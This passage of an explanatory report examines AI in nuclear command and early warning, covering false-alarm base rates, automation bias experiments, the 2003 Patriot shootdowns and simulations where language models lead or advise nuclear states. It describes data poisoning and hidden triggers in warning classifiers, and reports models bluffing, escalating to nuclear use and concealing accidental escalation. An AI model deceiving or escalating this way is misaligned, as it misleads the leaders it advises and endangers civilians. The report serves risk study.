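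British official documents discuss using AI to combine sensor data and better inform military decisions, but do not explicitly connect it with nuclear weapons. French official sources describe uses in early warning and in evaluating courses of action, but also say little about nuclear forces. Saltini attributes the French reticence to doubts about the technology's maturity and to a conservative national debate in which new ideas about deterrence can seem disruptive. France also plans to keep operating without AI in extreme situations.

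Like the United States, all four countries appear to accept that people should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The survey dates from November 2023, and several generations of more capable models have come out since, so it is a better guide to national attitudes than to current equipment.

### The case for adoption

Commanders argue first that they collect more information than people can read. Cotton said that without AI, terabytes of data would "hit the floor". The best example comes from conventional war. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes a demonstration in which 20 people did work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003. They used the Maven Smart System, the current version of the targeting platform used in Iran. If AI could save even a tenth as much labour in nuclear intelligence, analysts could study many reports they now ignore.

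By processing more data, AI could also help militaries spot launch preparations earlier. A submarine leaving port, a change in radio traffic, or extra fuel trucks at a missile base may mean nothing alone. Software that tracks all three could detect when they happen together and alert an analyst days before a launch. This might give leaders time to telephone the other side or move their own forces to safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* accepts that better detection could strengthen deterrence, provided that militaries manage the hazards.

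AI could also check doubtful warnings. In 1983 a program that tracked the positions of the sun, the clouds and the satellite might have shown Petrov that a reflection was likely. But better checking does not always require AI, since ordinary software was enough to deal with NORAD's 1980 fault. AI should help more with combinations of signals that no engineer thought to write a rule for.

The case for using AI in cyber defence is harder to reject. Digital equipment has weaknesses that older analogue equipment did not, and attackers can use AI to look for them. A state that refused to use AI to search its own networks would let its opponents find the flaws first. Defensive AI can do much of this work on copies of the software, without any control over live systems.

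Finally, faster processing might give leaders more time. Suppose a missile will arrive in 30 minutes. Detecting it, judging the warning and briefing the president take 15 minutes, and launching a response takes another five. The president then has:

30 − 15 − 5 = 10 minutes

If AI cut the first stage from 15 minutes to 10, the president would have 15 minutes instead of 10. If the missile came from a submarine and took 15 minutes to arrive, the same improvement would still leave the president no time (15 − 10 − 5 = 0). Better software also can't shorten the wait for a missile to rise above a radar's horizon.

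The time saved helps only if the person deciding gets to use it. Neuman called speed "probably the most critical thing", and a military that values speed might use the extra minutes to act sooner. A panellist at the February meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human contacts move slowly. Hays likewise wants the United States to put resilience ahead of speed.

The case for AI is therefore strongest for work that takes hours or days, such as reading intelligence, finding software flaws and planning repairs, when people have time to check the results. It is weakest in the last few minutes before a launch decision, when leaders most want help.

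### Where does NC3 end?

A government could keep AI out of every system it labels NC3 and still have AI influence a nuclear decision, because many sensors, databases and intelligence offices outside the NC3 network feed information into it. The label is also unclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and most parts of the American network serve conventional forces too.

Suppose a classifier in an ordinary intelligence system labels eight trucks leaving a Russian base as missile launchers in satellite images. An analyst uses a language model to summarize that week's reports, and the summary states that Russia is dispersing its nuclear forces. A second analyst quotes the summary in a briefing for senior commanders. Two days later, a radar detects a possible missile. The radar and the launch system contain no AI, but the officers judging the warning already believe that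 Russia has been preparing for war.

Each link in this example is plausible. CSET reports that US regional and specialist commands around the world have adopted systems such as Maven, and GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that STRATCOM relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Shanahan is mainly concerned that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. An officer who knows that a claim came from a classifier can ask to see the image, but after two summaries the claim may look like an established fact.

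The same hidden influence could undermine the cross-checking of sources, because two agencies that send matching reports may have relied on the same classifier and repeated its mistake.

Shanahan proposes that US leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options. Shanahan also wants militaries to trace how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, and to tell senior leaders what they find. Disclosure would take little effort and is worth having, but it would be hard to enforce. Analysts may not know which tools produced the reports they receive from other agencies, and as AI becomes part of ordinary office software, almost every document might carry the same warning. A more useful label would identify which claims depend on AI and link them to the original evidence, so that an officer with only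 a few minutes could check the claim most important to the decision.

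## How could AI mislead the people who judge a missile warning?

Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost any warning of one is likely to be false, however good the software behind it. AI could make false warnings less frequent, but it could also make the remaining ones more convincing by hiding the kinds of contradictions that have exposed false warnings in the past.

### Why most alarms would still be false

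Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and never misses a real attack, and that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 years, the system would give about 10,000 false alarms and one real one. If a is the average number of attacks a year and f is the average number of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real is:

a ÷ (a + f)

| Yearly chance of attack | One false alarm a year | One false alarm every ten years |
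|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (calm) | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 (crisis) | About 1% | About 9% |

These numbers are illustrative, since no one knows the real chance of an attack. A tenfold cut in false alarms would help greatly, because leaders would face a tenth as many dangerous moments. But even in the crisis, ten out of every 11 alarms from the better system would be false. A crisis may also cause more false alarms, as both sides move forces and jam each other's sensors. If false alarms doubled, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 9% to about 5%.

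Engineers can always cut false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system reports an attack, but the system will then miss more real attacks. A claim that AI has reduced false alarms therefore means little unless it comes with the number of real launches the AI missed.

### What the software has never seen

The United States has decades of recordings of missile tests and space launches, so a classifier can learn from many examples of a rising missile. There are no examples of a nuclear attack for it to learn from, and one might involve hundreds of missiles, jamming and damaged sensors, perhaps after weeks of conventional war. The classifier could therefore be excellent at recognising launches but unreliable at recognising attacks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) similarly argues that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context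 that an AI system may lack.

Engineers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) warns that a language model could be trained on nuclear crisis scenarios it wrote itself, because real ones are so scarce. Training would then reinforce any mistaken beliefs in the scenarios as if they came from real crises.

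Even a well-trained program can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. For example, a program trained on satellite data from spring and summer might have no examples of the autumn sunlight that caused the Soviet system's false alarm in 1983. A new type of missile or an ageing sensor could cause the same problem. The program may give no sign that its output is unreliable, as with the overconfident US Air Force classifier.

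An AI model's good results on one task are also weak evidence that it will do well on another. Participants in the 2026 Federation of American Scientists meeting described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

### Fluent mistakes and missing reasons

Language models can also invent details and state them confidently. Given a sensor report that no radar has yet confirmed a launch, a model might write "radar confirmation pending", which suggests that confirmation is on its way. If a model got each statement right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, about 18% of its 20-statement summaries would contain at least one mistake.

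A memo published by the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing models under realistic conditions, with data like what they would handle in service, to measure how often they make up information. Much of that data is secret, so good scores on public tests are only a rough guide.

It is also hard to find out why an AI system reached its answer, because a neural network's score comes from a vast number of small calculations that even specialists often cannot explain. In June 1980, odd and conflicting missile counts made officers suspicious of the warning. They would not have seen those counts if an AI system had reduced them to a single line reading "attack likely, 94%".

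The wording and colour of a display can mislead too. Jon Wolfsthal, then head of the federation's global risk programme, compared a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the second adds a guess about what the other side intends.

### Deliberate deception

An attacker would usually want to hide its missiles, so it might try to make real launches look harmless, or cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing them. A third party that wants two nuclear states to fight would have more reason to fake an attack. Strategists call a war provoked this way a catalytic war.

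Fooling the sensors would be difficult because an attacker would need to fake both a missile's heat and a matching radar track. In principle, it would be easier to corrupt the data on its way to the screen, as test software did by accident at NORAD in 1979.

An attacker could also slip false examples into the data a warning program learns from, which is called data poisoning. If someone labelled recordings of a certain missile as space launches, the program would learn to mistake that missile for a space launch. An attacker could also plant a hidden trigger, which leaves the program working normally until a particular signal appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the trigger because the testers do not know what signal to try.

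Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings of real people, can mislead the people judging a warning without fooling any sensors. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate a leader's statements during a crisis, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts the signs analysts watch for. A fake recording of an enemy president ordering a strike, released just before a false alarm, could remove the kind of political doubt that helped during the 1960 and 1995 alarms.

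A fake recording could mislead a leader even if experts exposed it within an hour, because the leader would already have had to decide by then. A secure line to the other side's leaders would help more than software for detecting fakes, as would a rule that no public recording counts as confirmation of an attack.

### When two sensors share one program

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree gives less protection if AI merges their data into a single judgement. But a program that analyses the data together may detect an attack too faint for either sensor to report alone. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, the political scientist Austin Long sees benefits in combining sensor data with records of past launches, and in quickly adding intelligence about an opponent's nuclear readiness or patrols.

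In the earlier example, two independent sensors would give false alarms at the same time only about once in 260 years. But if one program interprets both sensors and wrongly reports an attack once every ten years, the combined system gives a false alarm just as often.

Adding intelligence reports can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of an attack in a given hour are 1 to 10,000 in calm times and 1 to 1,000 in a crisis. During a crisis, a sensor picks up a signal that is 100 times as likely during an attack as at other times. The signal raises the odds to 1 to 10, a chance of about 9%. A program whose inputs include reports of the crisis could correctly give this figure. But an officer who thinks the figure comes from the sensors alone might raise the odds tenfold to allow for the crisis, and conclude that the chance of an attack is 50%.

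A safer design would use separate programs for the satellites and the radars, built by different teams from different training data. Officers would see each program's result, with the merged judgement as a supplement. They would also need to know whether the merged judgement included political intelligence. This design would cost more, and the programs could still share a flaw if both teams started from the same commercial model.

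### Do people overrule a machine that is wrong?

Governments often answer these worries by promising that a person will check the AI's output. This check helps only if the person is willing to disagree with the AI. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, could make the check worthless.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's planes or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, the person then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The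 researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore rely on it more than people who know nothing about it, which matters for militaries that plan to give officers a short introductory course.

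These figures measure reliance rather than bias, because they include people who rightly followed good advice. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined right and wrong AI advice separately. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer themselves.

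| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public group to follow bad advice. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain it. Military training may explain it, but the study could not test that directly. The gap may also reflect other differences, since the two groups took the test three years apart and the public group came from nine countries.

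The last row of the table shows that resisting bad advice and using good advice are separate skills. Kahn and colleagues call a failure to follow correct advice "algorithm aversion", though they acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer. Aversion can also be deadly, as when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

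Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but an exaggerated claim of reliability could mislead even careful officers. A real record of success can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

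This result is the most troubling one for missile warning. In the calm-year example, AI that cut false alarms from one a year to one every ten years would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1 in 10,000 to only 1 in 1,000. But officers who had not seen a false alarm for ten years might greatly overestimate the chance that the next alarm was real.

The experiments are a limited guide to nuclear warning because their participants worked alone, had seconds to decide and risked nothing. The experiments also left out errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine gives no alert. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that people may be unlikely to oppose an AI system that reports a nuclear launch. Yet in every known false alarm, people rejected what the machines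 showed. They had time and, in most cases, other evidence, so the outcome may depend less on human nature than on whether officers can still check the AI against other evidence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the rules for this mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when an occasional mistake would hardly matter. Patriot used the same approach in skies full of friendly aircraft.

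During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. These two made up 18% of the 11 US engagements.

The board's explanation starts with base rates. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were watching, and they may have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could cause a disaster.

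The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* states that Patriot mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly, but FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working.

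Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before Patriot fired. Radar interference later produced a false missile track, and an officer, intending only to prepare, ordered the launchers to be ready. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The officer could have prevented the shot but either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

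The Army had taught the crews to trust Patriot, so their trust was not simply a weakness of individual judgement. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misidentified targets, but crews did not learn this in training. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned of such problems in 1992. The Army nevertheless reduced the crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

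Several command posts judge a nuclear missile warning together, whereas a Patriot crew may have only seconds to act and can be almost cut off from other units. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot units received too little data from other systems, so isolating sensors is not a good way to deal with shared errors. Still, missile-warning officers face the same long wait as Patriot crews for an event that hardly ever happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

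The Army now teaches Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to question it. Hawley wrote in 2017 that their training was still not much longer than before, and he doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system at all.

### Where AI could reduce errors

Long thinks the risk that AI will cause a false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in today's partly automated system. This is plausible for narrow tasks. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reject false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a heat source with the recorded signatures of known missiles, or spot a failing sensor from unusual readings.

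These tools can be trained on the many launches, fires and reflections that officers have already identified. Engineers could then test the software on years of records not used in training and count its false alarms and missed launches. They could also compare its results with those of ordinary software on the same records.

Proving that serious false alarms had become rare would be much harder. If a new system ran for three years without one, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that its true rate was below about one a year. Showing that the rate was below one every ten years would take 30 years without one. Testing the system on old records would shorten the wait, but only if future conditions resembled past ones.

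The tests should also include the people who judge the warnings. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes trying systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers could secretly mix false warnings with realistic simulated attacks, and measure how often teams with and without AI believed the false warnings or dismissed the simulated attacks. If the teams with AI made fewer errors of both kinds, including on tricks that the designers had not prepared for, that would be good evidence in AI's favour. No one has published such a result for nuclear warning.

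### Who gets the time that AI saves?

If faster processing saves five minutes, the president may not get them, because staff might use the time to present more options and give longer briefings. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that AI analysis would encourage quicker decisions and speed up a conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before.

Evidence from conventional war partly supports this fear. In the war with Iran, AI tools gave US commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, and Kahn and colleagues describe the tools as a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets so quickly. US forces used the time saved to carry out more strikes. Striking targets was the purpose of the campaign, so this does not show that nuclear commanders would do the same, but many of them will have learned their habits in such wars.

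AI could also speed up a crisis before any missile appears. Suppose each side takes six hours to notice and answer the other's military moves, so that four moves take a day. If AI cuts each response to 30 minutes, the same four moves take two hours. Diplomats would then have 22 fewer hours to make the president's final decision unnecessary, even though AI might give the president five more minutes to make it.

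If a government wanted its leader to have the time that AI saves, it could require this in its procedures, for example by reserving the extra minutes for checking the original sensor data. It could then run exercises to measure how much time the leader actually had. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways of achieving the same benefit, including changes in doctrine. One such change is planning to ride out an attack, which would give a leader far more time than any software could but would risk losing the silo missiles.

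## How do language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers have tested language models by having them lead fictional nuclear states and by asking them to advise real ones. The results vary widely, even for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in at least 93% of trials in one experiment, but recommended using them in less than 2% of its answers in another. Much of that gap comes from the tests' rules and wording. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a model's advice depends on how someone asks for it than that language models favour nuclear war.

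### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and jumps in escalation were hard to predict. Some simulations became arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

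*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how three OpenAI models and 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Each model simulated the discussion within a team. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The two newer models were more likely than the experts to let a new AI weapon pick targets, but all three were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not uniformly more aggressive.

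The models were poor at playing particular kinds of people. Teams of simulated pacifists behaved much like teams of simulated "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated advisers rarely argued. This counts against using such models to predict how a particular foreign leader would react, one of the uses Hays imagined for nuclear command.

### Payne's crisis games

The most widely reported experiment comes from King's College London. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, over 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

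On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move (its signal) and privately chose its actual move (its action), so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time and could not react to each other until the next turn. They had 30 options, described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more extreme option gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was wider. A side won by getting far enough ahead or by leading when time ran out.

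Payne also added accidents. Once a side was at least threatening to consider nuclear weapons, each of its actions had a 5–15% chance of being one to three steps more extreme than it intended. Only that side knew the escalation was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games reaching nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
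| Games reaching all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% (accidents only) |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

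The 95% figure includes every game in which either side chose a qualifying option even once. No model chose such options in more than about 11% of its actions. The qualifying options appear to be all those ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of these are threats against cities, so some of the games counted may have involved no nuclear explosion.

After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Payne told Axios that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels of escalation it usually went further than it had announced.

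### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except the 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had one after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between the two settings. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. In a contest over mining rights, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

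Its opponents did not predict this. The models usually predicted one another's moves fairly well, but they expected GPT-5.2 to remain as restrained at the end as it had been earlier. In one game, Gemini even noted that repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, then predicted that there would be no strike. Forecasting software for real crises could likewise be accurate on most days and still miss a sudden escalation.

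The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the models were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But the mining contest had a deadline and no threat to a country's survival, and GPT-5.2 still went at least as far in it as in any game without a deadline. Time pressure therefore probably matters by itself, though GPT-5.2 played only two mining games against other models. A missile warning also imposes a deadline, so a military that tested a model only in unhurried exercises could badly misjudge how it would behave in the last ten minutes.

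Of these experiments, the first-strike scenario came closest to presenting a doubtful warning. The models received intelligence reports that the other side was preparing a massive nuclear attack. In one game, Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. In another, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. Neither model could examine the evidence behind the reports the way officers did in 1979 and 1980.

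### Why no model backed down

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. Models that were losing did sometimes become less violent. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up about 7% of all actions. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

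The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A state that chose a milder option than its opponent lost territory, and territory decided the winner. Giving up an outpost to end the crisis could only put a state further behind, because no state could win by compromise and deaths did not affect the score.

The games also did not guarantee a second strike. If an all-out attack gained enough territory, the attacker won before the other side had another turn, so the games left out much of what makes deterrence work.

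The scoring can't fully explain the models' behavior, though, because GPT-5.2 repeatedly lost by showing restraint under the same rules. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's training gave it a high threshold for violence, which a deadline could overcome.

The accidents distorted the results too. They could only make an action more extreme, and 46 occurred in 18 games. A three-step accident could turn moving nuclear weapons forward into a nuclear strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, points out that accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and that Payne's totals for each model include actions the model did not choose. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two wars and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, which were extreme choices but not attacks on cities.

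The models' behavior after accidents is more worrying. The instructions invited them to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In a real crisis, a useful adviser would suggest telephoning the other side to explain.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, then gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. They instructed each model to act as an adviser and recommend one option from a list.

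In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The models recommended one of the nuclear options in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu AI's GLM) of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

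The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% they gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, but a check showed that the order had only a small effect on the answers.

This matters in practice because people can ask again. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time in a given crisis. The chance that at least one of five attempts produces that advice is:

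1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A staff officer who wanted to make a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then put only that answer in the briefing. Requiring staff to report every run would help. Consistent advice can still be incautious, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer five times on 72% of prompts, the highest share of the eight models, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

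The models' answers depended more on which country they advised than on how the prompt was worded. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option raised the share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference to the other five.

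A fixed list of options can also force a model into advice it would not otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, the models' alternatives mostly combined the listed options or added conditions to them, as in diplomacy backed by pressure.

### The same question in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether language affects a model's decision to recommend a nuclear strike. Nine models each advised a country on the last move of a contest over a fictional mineral. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt said the leadership expected the model to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics.

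The language used had a large effect on some models. When the country was already winning easily and a launch was pointless, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. Its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese when the two sides were level, but only from 97% to 90% when the country was losing badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also more cautious in Japanese when it was far ahead. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

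Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to use English and 37% when told to use Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and Claude did mention moral consequences more often in Japanese. But telling it to reason in French also brought its launches to zero when it was far ahead, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

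With the English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, the launch rate in that situation was 40%. Telling the model to do all its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, raised the rate to 93%, a bigger change than translating the whole prompt into Japanese produced.

### One model, three experiments

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

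| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Final move, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state against a nuclear rival | 100% of games |
| Payne, without a deadline | Lead a state against a nuclear rival | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one option in a written scenario | Under 2% of answers |

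Part of the difference arises because some results are percentages of games and others are percentages of single answers. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, which is still far below 100%. The remaining gap is what one would expect if the model responded to the goal it was given. It launched almost every time when told to win at no risk, and almost never when asked for advice on a realistic crisis.

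OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models since these experiments, so the exact percentages are out of date. The sensitivity to wording may persist in newer models, since it appeared in both the 2024 and 2026 models.

### Can users make models more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a version of the 2024 game with eight countries and tested two simple ways to reduce escalation. Lowering the model's "temperature" (a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words) from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Having the model write down ways to reduce risk before it acted reduced the score by 57% and ended nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

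The remedies are easy to apply and worth using, but this evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. The study tested one small model, Mistral-7B, in a scenario that began peacefully. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is mild. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2's most likely answer was to launch, so a lower temperature would not have prevented a launch.

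If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, a careless or aggressive user could presumably raise it just as easily. Advice to escalate less is also not always better. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and in Payne's games GPT-5.2's opponents exploited its restraint.

### Would people have behaved differently?

Payne's games, the study by Jensen and colleagues, and the 2024 Taiwan game don't show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne describes the rates of nuclear use as remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have faced real deaths, and no people played Payne's games. Human players who knew that only territory counted might also have used nuclear weapons freely. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with either, partly because experts disagree so much that they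 would have needed a large and varied group. Human experts did play the 2024 Taiwan game, but it had no nuclear options.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models produce data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, given the public texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. Much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early, and private doubts rarely become public.

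This explanation is plausible, though outsiders cannot check it without the training data. If it is right, using the models as advisers would be risky, because a model that has absorbed exaggerated threats may repeat them as sincere advice. Panda and Reddie would rather use language models to write scenarios, suggest an opponent's possible responses and sort through notes after a game, with people still making the decisions.

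### Deciding, recommending and drafting

Rivera and Payne tested models that make decisions on their own. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so these games mostly concern a risk that governments say they will avoid. The games would matter much more if a government let software agents manage a crisis.

The benchmark and the Japanese study are closer to how models are likely to be used, because in both the model gives advice. But neither measures what a person would do with that advice. Rivera and colleagues warned that officials might rely on it so heavily that the model was in effect deciding. The experiments on automation bias make that plausible, but their participants were identifying aircraft rather than judging strategy.

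Militaries are more likely to ask a model for a list of options than for a single recommendation. A model could then influence a crisis by leaving an option out, even if it never proposed a strike. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy privately agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey. If a list had contained only threats, blockades and air strikes, a tired president might not have noticed that a trade was missing.

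The experiments provide little evidence about this risk. Payne's models never conceded anything, but the scoring punished concessions. The models that answered "None of the above" often proposed diplomacy, which suggests that they can draft milder options when they are free to. Researchers could test the risk directly by asking models and experienced officials to write options for the same crises, then having other experts look for omissions without knowing who wrote which list. Teams of officers could then choose from the lists, which would show whether a missing option changed their decisions.

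## Would automatic retaliation deter attack or make accidents more likely?

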